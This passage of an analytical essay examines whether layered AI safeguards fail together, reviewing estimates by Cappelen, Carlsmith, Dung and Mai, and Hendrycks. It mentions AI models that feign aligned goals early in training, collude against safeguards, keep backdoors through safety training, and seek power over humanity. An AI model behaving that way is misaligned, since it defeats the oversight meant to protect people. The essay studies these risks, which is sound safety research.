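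Bengio and colleagues make two other remarks, about 40 pages apart, that would extend the point to all four slices of the 2025 diagram, although they do not combine them. Companies may invest too little in safety because much of the harm from AI falls on other people, and individual organisations may invest too little in societal resilience because its benefits are spread so widely. In both cases, whoever pays for the protection gets only part of the benefit, so the slices would have a related economic weakness.

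The report recognises that failures can be shared. A small number of AI models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to many sectors, and even models from different companies may have vulnerabilities in common. The chapter on resilience gives the example of Hurricane Sandy in New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail disruption kept airline staff from getting to work, a problem that inspecting only the airports would have missed. The report does not apply the same reasoning to the safeguards inside a single AI company.

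The 2026 report has another diagram that is closer to Reason's ideas than its Swiss cheese diagram is. It shows risk management as a cycle in which an organisation identifies, analyses and reduces risks. Governance is at the centre and helps these three activities succeed. Bad governance would therefore damage all of them. Defence in depth is only one of many methods for reducing risks, so all its layers would depend on governance too. The report also lists methods that could link the two diagrams, including probabilistic risk assessment and system safety analysis, which looks for hazards that arise from interactions between components, people and their environment.

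The separation may result only from organising a long report by topic. It still matters because a reader who looks only at the Swiss cheese diagram will probably conclude that the way to reduce risk is to add layers.

### The plans of Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Two leading developers also rely on defence in depth. According to Dung and Mai, Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, proposes an array of safety techniques and explicitly appeals to defence in depth for misuse, meaning harm that people deliberately cause with AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI gives defence in depth more prominence, listing it among its core principles in *How we think about safety and alignment*.

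Neither fact shows that a company has checked whether its layers would fail together. The DeepMind plan is about technical safety, as its title indicates, and can reasonably leave budgets and deadlines to other documents. But a list of techniques alone isn't enough to estimate how likely all the layers are to fail together, because the company writing the plan also decides how much time and money each layer gets.

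### Ten weak techniques or one good one

Dung and Mai take the question of protections failing together more seriously than the reports do, and say that nobody had treated it in its own right before. They interpret the holes in Reason's model as conditions under which a protection fails, then use a simple example to show why it matters when protections share those conditions.

Suppose that one safety technique fails one time in a hundred. The alternative is to use ten techniques that each fail one time in ten, where a disaster requires all ten to fail. If they fail independently, the risk is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that they all fail in the same cases, the risk is one in ten, which is the same as using any one of them alone and ten times the risk of using the single better technique.

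Real stacks presumably lie between these extremes, but the benefit disappears quickly as shared causes account for more of the failures. In the beta-factor model, if a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each technique's failures, the ten together are no better than the one good technique. If it accounts for only 1%, the joint risk is about one in a thousand, which is still ten million times the risk with independent failures.

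### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai then consider seven techniques for alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. Three resemble how companies already train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces or supplements the human raters with an AI model that follows written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

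The other four are more varied:

- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them.
- In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, and developers use the combined results to train a stronger one.
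- Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals of its own.

For each technique, Dung and Mai ask whether it is vulnerable to seven failure modes. They define a failure mode as a condition in which there is a non-negligible chance that the technique fails to provide safety. The seven are:

1. the safety tax, when a developer is unwilling or unable to bear the cost of making a system safe;
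2. capability jumps, when AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very fast or suddenly;
3. early deception, when models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals;
4. collusion, when AI systems that should check one another cooperate against the safeguards;
5. emergent misalignment, when training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly in many other areas;
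6. hard evaluation, when judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
7. bad generalisation, when a model behaves well in training and dangerously in new situations.

The safety tax can be money, but it is often a loss of performance, and the higher it is, the stronger the incentive to skip the safety measure. Dung and Mai give the extreme example of a rule that nobody may build AI more capable than the systems of 2010. Such a rule would prevent a catastrophe, but developers would have to give up so much that many would ignore it.

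The table shows how Dung and Mai mark each technique.

| Technique | Is the safety tax a failure mode? | Other failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | All except collusion |
| AI feedback | No | All six |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | No | All six |
| Representation engineering | No | Early deception, bad generalisation |
| Debate | Unclear | All except early deception |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | Bad generalisation |
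| Scientist AI | Yes | None marked, but capability jumps and collusion are unclear |

The three techniques closest to current practice have a low safety tax and share almost all their failure modes. A developer could use all three and still have no protection against five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the standard training process that all three depend on. The two techniques with a high safety tax depart from that process and so have different weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well, since the only failure mode marked for both is bad generalisation.

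These marks are the judgements of two people, who call their analysis exploratory and uncertain. Some marks conflict with the accompanying text. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. If so, it would have four failure modes, twice as many as representation engineering, and would no longer be among the techniques with the fewest. The text also counts capability jumps as a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the table leaves this open. The finding that costly techniques fail under different conditions still holds after these corrections, but it depends mainly on Scientist AI, which is still a proposal.

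The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is. Two techniques can share a failure mode that never occurs, or can be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail on different occasions. Some experimental evidence does support the general worry, though. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made it misbehave. Human feedback, further training on good examples and training against attacks could all fail to remove it, even in combination.

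### How competition chooses the layers

Dung and Mai say they set aside the sociotechnical side of safety, which covers people and institutions as well as machines, to keep the analysis focused. They also exclude monitoring and governance controls, though they accept that these could be valuable parts of a full defence. But one of their failure modes, the safety tax, still involves organisations because it concerns what a developer is prepared to give up, while the others mostly concern how AI systems behave or how hard a task is. In their drawing, Dung and Mai give the safety tax as an example of a failure mode that could pass through the layers.

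They expect private AI companies to avoid techniques with a high safety tax because of the risk of falling behind. Together with the table, this means that competition favours the techniques most likely to fail together. A company under race pressure may still install several layers, and an inspector who counted them would find nothing missing. The weakness would lie in the managers' earlier decision about which kinds of technique had an acceptable safety tax, and that decision fits Reason's definition of a latent condition very well.

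A technique is cheap largely because it fits into the existing training process, so cheap techniques share the weaknesses of that process. Avoiding those weaknesses usually means replacing part of the process, which costs money and may produce a less capable model.

Representation engineering is an important exception. Dung and Mai describe it as low-cost, with no known large loss of performance, although they later rate its tax as moderate. By their ratings, adding it to the three low-tax techniques would reduce the unprotected conditions from five to two, leaving only early deception and bad generalisation. Even a company in a hurry could therefore choose a more varied stack, though it is less clear that it would. Bengio and colleagues report that production systems have so far made little use of interpretability techniques, which include representation engineering, and that current methods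 for understanding models remain unreliable.

Race pressure may also do damage through the second failure mode, very rapid gains in capability, which become more likely if companies push to move faster. Dung and Mai mark four of the seven techniques as vulnerable to such gains and two others as vulnerable to the safety tax. They mark only representation engineering as vulnerable to neither. The seven techniques look much less diverse when compared by how a race would affect them than when compared by design. Dung and Mai seem to recognise part of this, since they suggest that political action to shape the course of AI development could be enormously valuable.

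### Cheap techniques done badly

The most doubtful marks in the table are those that exempt cheap techniques from the safety tax. Dung and Mai exempt human feedback because it has commercial value. It makes models more helpful and less likely to insult customers, so companies would use it even if they weren't worried about catastrophe. That is a good argument that companies will use human feedback, but it doesn't show that they will use it carefully enough to prevent a catastrophe.

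Using the technique carefully also takes time and money. A company must decide whether to hire raters who understand the subject, how long to give them for each answer, and whether to delay a release to investigate a strange test result. These choices matter because the technique works only if the raters can recognise good behaviour. Researchers are developing tools to help people judge difficult answers, but Bengio and colleagues note that nobody outside the companies knows how much developers use them to train the most advanced models.

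The commercial motive can even work against safety. Bengio and colleagues point out that models trained too hard to win human approval may flatter or deceive users. Customers may well like the flattery, so a company could spend heavily on human feedback and improve its product while making the safeguard worse.

Under Dung and Mai's definition, a failure mode need only create a non-negligible chance that a technique fails, so unwillingness to pay can be one even when the tax is low. A high tax may remove a slice entirely, as when a company decides not to build a Scientist AI. When the tax is low, the slice remains but its holes may grow. Larger holes are harder for an outsider to see than a missing slice, because the company can truthfully report that it uses the technique.

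Small losses of quality in each layer can combine into a large one. If three layers would otherwise fail independently and haste triples the failure rate of each, the chance that all three fail becomes 27 times as high. Haste corresponds to the bad state in the two-state model. If Dung and Mai had marked the safety tax as a possible failure mode of all seven techniques, it would have been the only failure mode in the table that all seven share.

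They come close to this point when explaining why a developer needs several layers. They argue that no safety technique can be perfectly reliable, because each depends on fallible things such as the people who write its code. But at a single company, the same overworked team may write the code for more than one layer, and adding layers would not then remove the problem.

Their remedy is partly organisational. They suggest political action to make developers more willing and able to pay, and publicly funded projects, which do not face the same competitive pressures and could pursue costly techniques such as Scientist AI. Public funding might well weaken race pressure, but it would not necessarily remove production pressure. NASA, a public agency, was trying to keep up a demanding launch schedule when it launched Challenger.

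## Do estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe allow for shared causes?

Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe usually multiply several probabilities together, as one would for a stack of safeguards that must all fail. Most estimators recognise that the layers could fail together, and some use formulas that allow for this, but they seldom enter numbers that account for it. Allowing for a shared cause barely changes the estimate of someone who already expects most layers to fail, but it can raise an optimist's estimate more than tenfold.

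### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, present what they call a Swiss cheese model of AI risk. Each slice is a "survival story", a way for humanity to avoid destruction by AI over the next few thousand years:

1. technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful;
2. cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so;
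3. alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity;
4. oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

One working layer is enough to prevent destruction, which here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

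These layers are much broader than a filter or a monitor inside one company, and the first is mostly a fact about nature. Cappelen and colleagues cite only the Wikipedia article for the Swiss cheese model, and their version has layers and holes but doesn't explain where the holes come from.

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying the four layers' chances of failure in the order above, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. This rule holds for any stack of layers, so their formula doesn't assume independence. They apply it to several imaginary forecasters. A "strong optimist" who gives every layer a 90% chance of working gets a 0.0001 probability of destruction, a "moderate optimist" at 50% per layer gets 0.0625, and a pessimist at 10% gets 0.6561. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's view unjustified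 and conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%.

### Separate arguments with a common cause

Cappelen and colleagues write that survival depends on how reliable each layer is and on whether the holes in different layers are independent, but they never investigate whether they are independent. Their strong optimist is 90% sure that oversight will work even if scientific barriers, a ban and alignment have all failed.

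They also describe the challenges to the four stories as "structurally independent". This may only mean that an optimist has to answer each challenge separately, which is reasonable. But one condition can make the conclusions of several logically separate arguments more likely. For example, the objections to a ban differ from the objections to oversight, yet a fierce race could both prevent the ban and leave too little time and money for oversight.

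Cappelen and colleagues treat the race between developers as an obstacle only to a ban. Each developer could gain a great deal and bears only part of the risk, and if it stops, its rivals will carry on. Cappelen and colleagues don't add that a developer in this position also has a reason to spend less on alignment and oversight.

Other parts of their argument come close to it. Cappelen and colleagues concede that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Safety techniques depend on fallible people and devices in both cases, and AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder both to control and to align. Their first objection to alignment starts from commercial competition, because companies will want AI workers that promote their success, often at a competitor's expense. They also argue that safe systems tempt developers to go further. As long as nothing goes wrong, researchers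 will keep making their systems more powerful, and they may give up a little control for a large gain in capability. Even the case against a technical plateau cites the money and talent going into AI.

So commercial ambition works against all four layers in their account, which makes it a strong candidate for a common cause. However, they don't consider it when choosing the numbers.

### Correcting the optimist's column

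Suppose that the strong optimist's 90% is the chance that each layer works when considered on its own. A race between companies doesn't change what is scientifically possible, so the technical plateau can stay as it is. Suppose also that one bad state, such as a fierce race, affects the other three layers, with the values of the two-state model. The bad state has a 10% probability, which here is a degree of belief about the world rather than a share of an organisation's time. In that state each of the three layers has a 50% chance of failing, and otherwise each has a 5.6% chance.

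The layers' chances of success, given that all earlier layers have failed, are then about 0.9, 0.9, 0.72 and 0.54. The last two are lower because each earlier failure among the three makes the bad state more likely. The risk of destruction rises from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 800.

The optimist could reply that the 90% figures already account for earlier failures, as the formula defines them. The figures then need no correction, but they imply a very confident view of the world. If the three layers fail half the time in the bad state, a total risk of 0.0001 requires the probability of that state to be below 1%. If the bad state has a 10% probability, each of the three layers must work nearly 80% of the time in it. Either position is defensible only with evidence about how companies and governments behave under pressure.

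Shared causes can raise the chance that several layers all fail, but no higher than the chance that the most reliable of them fails. The table applies this limit to the last three layers for each forecaster, again treating the figures as each layer's chance of working on its own.

| Forecaster | Chance that each layer works, in order | Probability of destruction given by Cappelen and colleagues | Upper limit with shared causes | Ratio |
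|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Alignment fan | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.216 | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4788 | 0.665 | 1.4 |
| Pessimist | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6561 | 0.81 | 1.2 |

The limits are extreme cases, not estimates, but they show that the pessimist can almost ignore dependence, while the strong optimist can't, because the low figure comes from the multiplication.

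This also affects one of the paper's two main conclusions, that modest disagreements about each layer compound into huge ones about the outcome. The optimist's and pessimist's probabilities of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. (Cappelen and colleagues describe this as the ratio of the two chances of survival, but that ratio is only about 3.) At the upper limits, the factor falls to 81. Some of the apparent disagreement about catastrophe may therefore come from multiplying the layers' probabilities as if the layers were independent.

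Their other conclusion, that the risk is significant, becomes stronger. They point out that if the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment or oversight must still have at least a 75% chance of working to keep the risk below 5%. That 75% has to hold in a world where no ban succeeded, quite possibly because of a race. The correction may also be too small, since they accept in a footnote that scientific progress depends on investment, talent and norms. A race brings plenty of investment and talent, so it could make a technical plateau less likely too.

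### Failures that help the next layer

Dependence between layers can also reduce the risk. Cappelen and colleagues think that AI accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a ban, because an accident could persuade people of the danger and give governments something specific to agree on. They cite the effect of Three Mile Island and other nuclear accidents on reactor building. If they are right, poor oversight of today's systems could strengthen the cultural plateau by causing accidents, and the two layers would partly compensate for each other.

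They illustrate the reverse with an imaginary case. In 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Since no disaster occurs, nobody intervenes, and by 2040 developers have built a system that gets past the technology and destroys humanity. Reason made a similar point about complacency in heavily protected plants.

The failure of a ban is therefore ambiguous evidence about the later layers. A ban may fail because oversight worked well and nothing alarming happened, which is mildly reassuring about those layers. It may also fail because governments and companies were racing and ignored serious accidents, which is a bad sign for them. The two-state correction covers only the second possibility. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to take that possibility seriously. Cars kill over a million people a year, yet car sizes continue to increase. An accident is also likely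 to lead to a ban only if it is plainly the fault of an AI system and hard to explain away as human error or a feature that developers can fix.

### Incentives as a premise

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, approaches the probability from the other direction. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out six premises that would together lead to catastrophe by 2070:

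1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways and cause great harm, for example more than $1 trillion of damage.
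5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied these probabilities. The result was about 5% in April 2021, and Carlsmith raised it to over 10% in May 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

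Incentives have their own premise in this calculation, the second, but it gives them little influence over the result. Carlsmith put that premise at 80%, so even certainty about it would multiply the total by only 1.25. Competition matters more through its effect on the later premises, where Carlsmith discusses it at some length.

Before deployment, competition may lead a developer to spend less time on safety and accept more risk to keep its position, which puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. After deployment, it can hinder attempts to correct a dangerous system. If making AI safe imposes an extra burden, which Carlsmith calls an alignment tax, those who take it on are at a disadvantage, including people trying to use safe AI systems to contain unsafe ones. A single cause, competition, therefore makes premises 2, 4 and 5 more likely. If fiercer competition raised each of their probabilities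 by a quarter, the estimate would nearly double, from 5% to about 10%.

Carlsmith treats shared causes better than *AI Survival Stories* does. His figures for premises 4 and 5 already assume strong incentives, because they are conditional on premise 2. But each premise gets only one number, which averages over mild and fierce races, so a reader can't tell how much of it is due to competition.

Carlsmith also does not assume that competition must ruin safety. Drug companies compete hard to be first, but drug safety has not generally collapsed, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability set a high enough minimum standard. Serious failures might also provoke product recalls, new laws or international agreements. As a counterexample, Carlsmith points to climate change, where decades of warnings have not solved the problem, partly because the people who can do the most harm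 suffer little of it themselves.

Carlsmith argues that as more developers become able to build such systems, the chance grows that at least one will be careless. Cappelen and colleagues similarly argue that small risks add up over thousands of years unless they are perfectly correlated. In both cases, correlation reduces the danger. If each of 100 systems has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. If they all fail in the same circumstances, it is 1%. Correlation between safeguard layers instead increases the danger, because a catastrophe requires every layer to fail, whereas one bad system out of 100 may be enough. A race can increase the danger both by adding developers and by weakening all the layers around each of their systems.

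### Risk factors outside the formula

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, give organisational and political conditions a more explicit role than Cappelen and colleagues do, but leave them out of the calculation. Their subject is human extinction from any cause, and AI is one of their five examples. They describe three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and recover. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

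p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience.

They use the formula to decide where to spend money. Halving any one of the three probabilities halves p, so they advise working out which can be halved the most times with the money available. Because each layer gets harder to improve, a large budget should end up spread over all three. They say they have not considered interactions between the layers. As an example of an interaction, they suggest that travel restrictions during a pandemic might delay research on a treatment but might also hinder terrorists.

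A later section of the paper discusses "underlying risk factors", events or conditions that weaken the defences without threatening extinction themselves, such as bad global governance or a regional war that damages cooperation between countries. These are very close to Reason's latent conditions, but on a global scale. The paper's example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two airliners collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted extra aircraft to the one where the collision happened, and the congestion prevented planes from using the separate routes for taxiing and take-off that would normally have kept them apart.

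The formula can show why such factors deserve attention. Suppose bad governance doubles each of c, g and e. Removing it would halve all three and so cut p by a factor of eight, as much as halving one layer's failure rate three times. An analyst who compares only spending on the three layers would miss this option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues seem to agree, since they conclude that dividing resources between layers is not necessarily the central task. They leave open whether it is better to reduce specific risks, whole classes of risk or the underlying factors.

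They also mention that safety rules can themselves create an organisational common cause. The threat of blame gives people a reason to avoid causing harm but also to hide problems, and concealment can weaken both prevention and response. Their remedies include making sure that warnings reach decision-makers. In their AI example, however, the cause is a sudden and unforeseen advance in an AI system's ability to learn, which excludes the case of a developer who knows about the danger and goes ahead under pressure from rivals.

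### A simulation with independent barriers

A risk model from June 2026 is more detailed than any of these and rests on the strongest assumption of independence. It combines fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to the failures that could produce it, with a simulation of uncertainty. The unwanted event is human loss of control over advanced AI by 2070. Six threats can lead to it, including deceptive AI, power-seeking AI and malicious misuse, and each must get past two or three barriers.

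For deceptive AI, for example, the model starts with a 20% chance that the threat arises. The barriers are training the AI to accept correction, which fails 60% of the time; monitoring and interpreting what the AI does, which fails 50% of the time; and alignment techniques meant to keep working as AI improves, which fail 45% of the time. Multiplying the four numbers gives 2.7%. The six threats together come to about 12.4% at the central values. Over 1,000 runs with inputs varied randomly within set ranges, the median was 12.8%, and 90% of results lay between 11.3% and 14.4%.

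The documentation lists independent barriers among the model's assumptions and warns that correlated failures could make the true risk higher. The upper limit, calculated as before from the same failure rates, is about 38%, or three times the headline figure. The total would reach this limit if the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their individual rates allow. The factor is modest because the barriers are already weak, each failing between 40% and 65% of the time at the central values.

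The narrow range of results is more misleading than the median. Each run draws its inputs independently, so a high value for one barrier tends to cancel out a low value for another. But a race or a shortage of safety staff would move many of these values in the same direction. So would errors of judgement by the modeller, who often had to infer the numbers from sources that did not state them.

The model's sensitivity test has a related weakness, because it varied the starting likelihoods of all six threats together but varied the barriers in groups of no more than three, and some not at all. Moving the threats to either end of their ranges changed the risk to 8.2% or 17.9%. The barriers appeared to matter much less, since no group changed the risk by more than about 10.5% of its value. But moving every barrier against loss of control to the strong or weak end of its range, with the threats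 at their central values, gives a risk of about 6.6% or 20.8%. On that comparison the barriers matter more than the threats, and a condition that weakened all of them would matter more than any group in the test.

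## Where do analyses that discuss organisations place them?

Writers on AI catastrophe who discuss organisations treat something like safety culture as another slice in the Swiss cheese model, organisational failure as a separate category of risk, or, as Reason did, the organisation as a cause of the holes in other safeguards. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a survey for general readers, does all three, but its Swiss cheese diagram shows culture only as a slice.

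Some safety scientists would drop the Swiss cheese model. They follow the engineer Nancy Leveson in analysing accidents as failures of control, which can start with software, a manager or a regulator. Her method is good at tracing organisational causes but doesn't measure them.

### What the placement does to an estimate

Each placement enters a risk calculation differently. The table shows what happens to the total risk if a company halves its organisational problem.

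| Placement | Role in the calculation | Effect of halving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| One more slice | One more factor to multiply | The total halves |
| A separate category | One more term to add | With four equal categories, the total falls by an eighth |
| A cause of holes | A change in the failure rate of every affected layer | With three affected layers, the total falls to an eighth |

The last row assumes that the organisation causes every failure of the three layers. If it causes only half of them, halving the organisational problem cuts each layer's failure rate by a quarter, and the total falls to 42% of what it was, which is still a bigger reduction than a slice would give.

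An analysis can place the organisation in more than one part of the model without contradiction, as long as it doesn't count the organisation's effect twice. An analyst who adds a culture slice that works nine times in ten divides the estimated risk by ten, as if a good culture stopped hazards by itself. This counts culture twice, because its effect should already show in how well the other layers work.

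### Safety culture as a slice

Hendrycks and colleagues sort the sources of catastrophe into malicious use (an intentional cause), an AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). The AI race and organisational risks have separate chapters. The chapter on organisational risks draws on disasters in other industries, including the 1979 escape of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people after a procedural failure and poor maintenance.

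The Swiss cheese diagram is in that chapter. Its suggested layers include safety culture, red teaming (having people attack a system to find its faults), anomaly detection (looking for unusual behaviour), information security and transparency. According to the caption, the model shows "how technical factors can improve organizational safety". Reason mostly argued the reverse, that an organisation affects the state of its technical defences.

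Technical work can also influence the organisation, as the caption says. In an earlier paper, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) point out that better anomaly detectors could make inspections cheaper and reduce alarm fatigue, in which staff stop reacting to warnings because there are so many. These are technical improvements to an organisation, but they have little to do with the Swiss cheese model. A reader who learns the model from this caption will not learn that managers create holes in the defences.

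Culture is also an odd thing to draw as a slice, because it doesn't block hazards directly, as a filter blocks a dangerous request. Culture affects whether the red team has enough time and whether anyone acts on its findings. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, cites the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system they can install. The paper adds that culture makes some safety actions possible and legitimate but does not carry them out.

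Hendrycks and colleagues give an example that fits the idea of a latent condition better than it fits their own diagram. According to Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, the US Air Force kept the codes that unlocked its intercontinental missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The locks themselves worked, but the people in charge of them had made them useless. Adding a slice labelled "culture" behind the locks would misdescribe what happened.

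### The overruled risk officer

The chapter also includes a short story about a company with a weak safety culture. The company hired its chief risk officer only to comply with regulation. The officer warns that the previous model was worryingly good at hacking and that the safeguards against misuse are not robust enough for a much more capable one. The other executives reply that the safeguards work well enough, that competitors have done much less, and that research will improve the safeguards before release, and the officer reluctantly signs.

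A few months after the release, a hacker uses the model to get further into a large bank's network than anyone had before. The company blocks that kind of help but makes no fundamental improvements. When the officer asks to delay the next model, the chief executive answers that the officer said the same last time and it turned out fine. The officer resigns but says nothing in public, because all employees have signed an agreement not to criticise the company. A more agreeable successor approves the next model, and terrorists use it to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

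The company in the story has several layers of defence: an evaluation of the model, safeguards against misuse, a risk officer's approval and a response to incidents. An inspector who checked only that these layers existed might be satisfied. But the evaluation is limited, the safeguards stay much as they were, the approval is a formality and the response deals with one symptom. The executives believe that past success proves the safeguards adequate, which weakens every layer, and the agreement keeps outsiders from hearing about it. Culture is plainly a cause of holes in this story. Because the story is fiction, it can't establish how often such things happen, but it does show that Hendrycks and colleagues had this mechanism in mind.

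The story also casts doubt on Hendrycks and colleagues' recommendation that AI companies employ a chief risk officer, since the company in the story has one. Kroll and colleagues offer a reason why the post may achieve little. In experiments on teams, appointing a devil's advocate has had limited effects when the dissent was insincere or others saw it as a procedural exercise. Kroll and colleagues conclude that a critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. The officer in the story has the information but no real influence. Some of Hendrycks and colleagues' other recommendations would help with that, such as an internal audit team that reports directly to the board.

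Near its end, the survey discusses how the four categories affect one another. In one scenario, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, someone leaks an AI system, and a malicious user gets hold of it. In another, a race and weak organisational safety lead researchers to mistake a gain in capability for a gain in safety. Development speeds up, which intensifies the race and leaves less time to learn how to control the models. In both scenarios, competition causes organisational failure, which in turn weakens safeguards. But each scenario follows one main weakness at a time, and the discussion doesn't cover how a race would affect all the slices in the Swiss cheese diagram.

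### Was there no pressure behind Challenger?

Hendrycks and colleagues put the race and the organisation in separate chapters, which affects how they read history. They use the Challenger disaster to show that disasters happen even without competitive pressure, since the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union had largely faded by January 1986. A later textbook, AI Safety Book, also has a separate section on organisational risks and makes the point even more bluntly. In that section, *Organizational Risks*, the model answer to a review question is that organisational negligence caused the disaster, "not competition".

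NASA was under heavy production pressure, as its launch schedule shows, though it may well be true that no race with Moscow hurried the launch. Kroll and colleagues write that pressures at both NASA and its contractor kept the engineers' warnings from being decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues half acknowledge this later in the same chapter, where they blame a "launch culture" in which keeping up the pace of launches took priority over safety. Blaming that culture is consistent with saying there was no race, because an organisation can be in a hurry without a rival, but a reader could still easily conclude that nobody was in a hurry.

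Hendrycks and colleagues' account of Chernobyl is harder to defend. They present it as an accident without external pressures, in which an inadequately prepared night shift mishandled a safety test. According to Kroll and colleagues, the test took place at night because staff had postponed it for many hours so that the reactor could keep supplying power while nearby factories met their end-of-quarter quotas. For years before that, the Soviet leadership had pressed for faster construction of nuclear plants, and the industry had ignored hazards and design flaws in its haste. The unprepared night shift was therefore partly a result of production pressure from outside the plant.

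Rivalry can also cause production pressure. Kroll and colleagues cite the submarine USS Scorpion, which sank after the US Navy, responding to the demands of the Cold War, cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. All these cases are disasters that someone chose to write about, so they can't show how often pressure does no harm. They do suggest that it is a mistake to treat organisational risk as the risk that remains when there is no race. A race is one of several things that can put an organisation under pressure, and the pressure works in much the same way whatever its source.

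### Culture and competition as systemic factors

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) place organisational causes among what they call systemic factors, which make accidents more or less likely without being failures themselves. These factors include safety culture, the cost of safety features, the size and computing budget of the safety team, whether a field rewards safety work, and how well informed and prudent its leaders are. The authors also list productivity pressure alongside competition pressure, and say both can lead teams to cut corners or ignore troubling signs.

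Hendrycks and Mazeika then connect these factors to a simple formula from risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The owner of a chemical plant, for example, can reduce hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. For AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika match alignment to hazard, monitoring to exposure, and robustness (the ability to withstand attacks and unusual situations) to vulnerability. Work on systemic safety can reduce all three.

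A bad systemic factor can presumably raise all three as well, which would make it a common cause. The formula can't be used to calculate by how much, because its multiplication sign only indicates that the terms interact, as Hendrycks and Mazeika warn.

They also reject the search for a single root cause, arguing that modern systems contain feedback loops and indirect causes that a chain of events leaves out. Research can therefore improve safety without fixing any particular failure, for instance by making a safety feature cheap enough that a company under pressure will still include it.

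Even this paper is not entirely consistent. Systemic safety affects alignment, monitoring and robustness, but the paper also counts it beside them as a layer, one of four research areas that together can provide defence in depth. A year later, the survey kept a diagram of the wider system of companies and other institutions, but the layers of defence appear only in the Swiss cheese diagram on the next page.

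### The case against working on components

Kroll and colleagues argue that most AI safety research neglects the system of people, incentives and rules in which a model operates. They divide this research into three groups. The first makes components more reliable, for example with better models and benchmarks. The second, which includes alignment and robustness research, raises the requirements on components. The third consists of procedures that nobody has shown to reduce risk, including much of the auditing and documentation of models.

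One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX-8. Under business pressure, Boeing cut back safety work on a new subsystem and told regulators that the subsystem's successful record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, and Boeing did not tell the pilots about key differences. A series of fatal accidents followed. Testing the subsystem in the tanker could not have revealed the problem, because it depended on the new aircraft, its pilots and what Boeing had told them.

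An organisation can also weaken a safeguard that has just worked. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank's bond portfolio. The risk department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and a run by depositors caused it to fail.

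Kroll and colleagues are less fair to the writers they criticise. They cite a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and others as an example of the belief that traditional safety concepts will not work for AI. Yet Hendrycks and Mazeika based their 2022 guide on those concepts and included a diagram adapted from Leveson's work. Kroll and colleagues also reject the question of existential risk from future AI, because they think it distracts from harm in real systems. Their argument does not support that rejection. If haste and ignored warnings can defeat the safeguards on an aircraft, they can presumably also defeat those on any very powerful AI system that people build.

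### Safety as a problem of control

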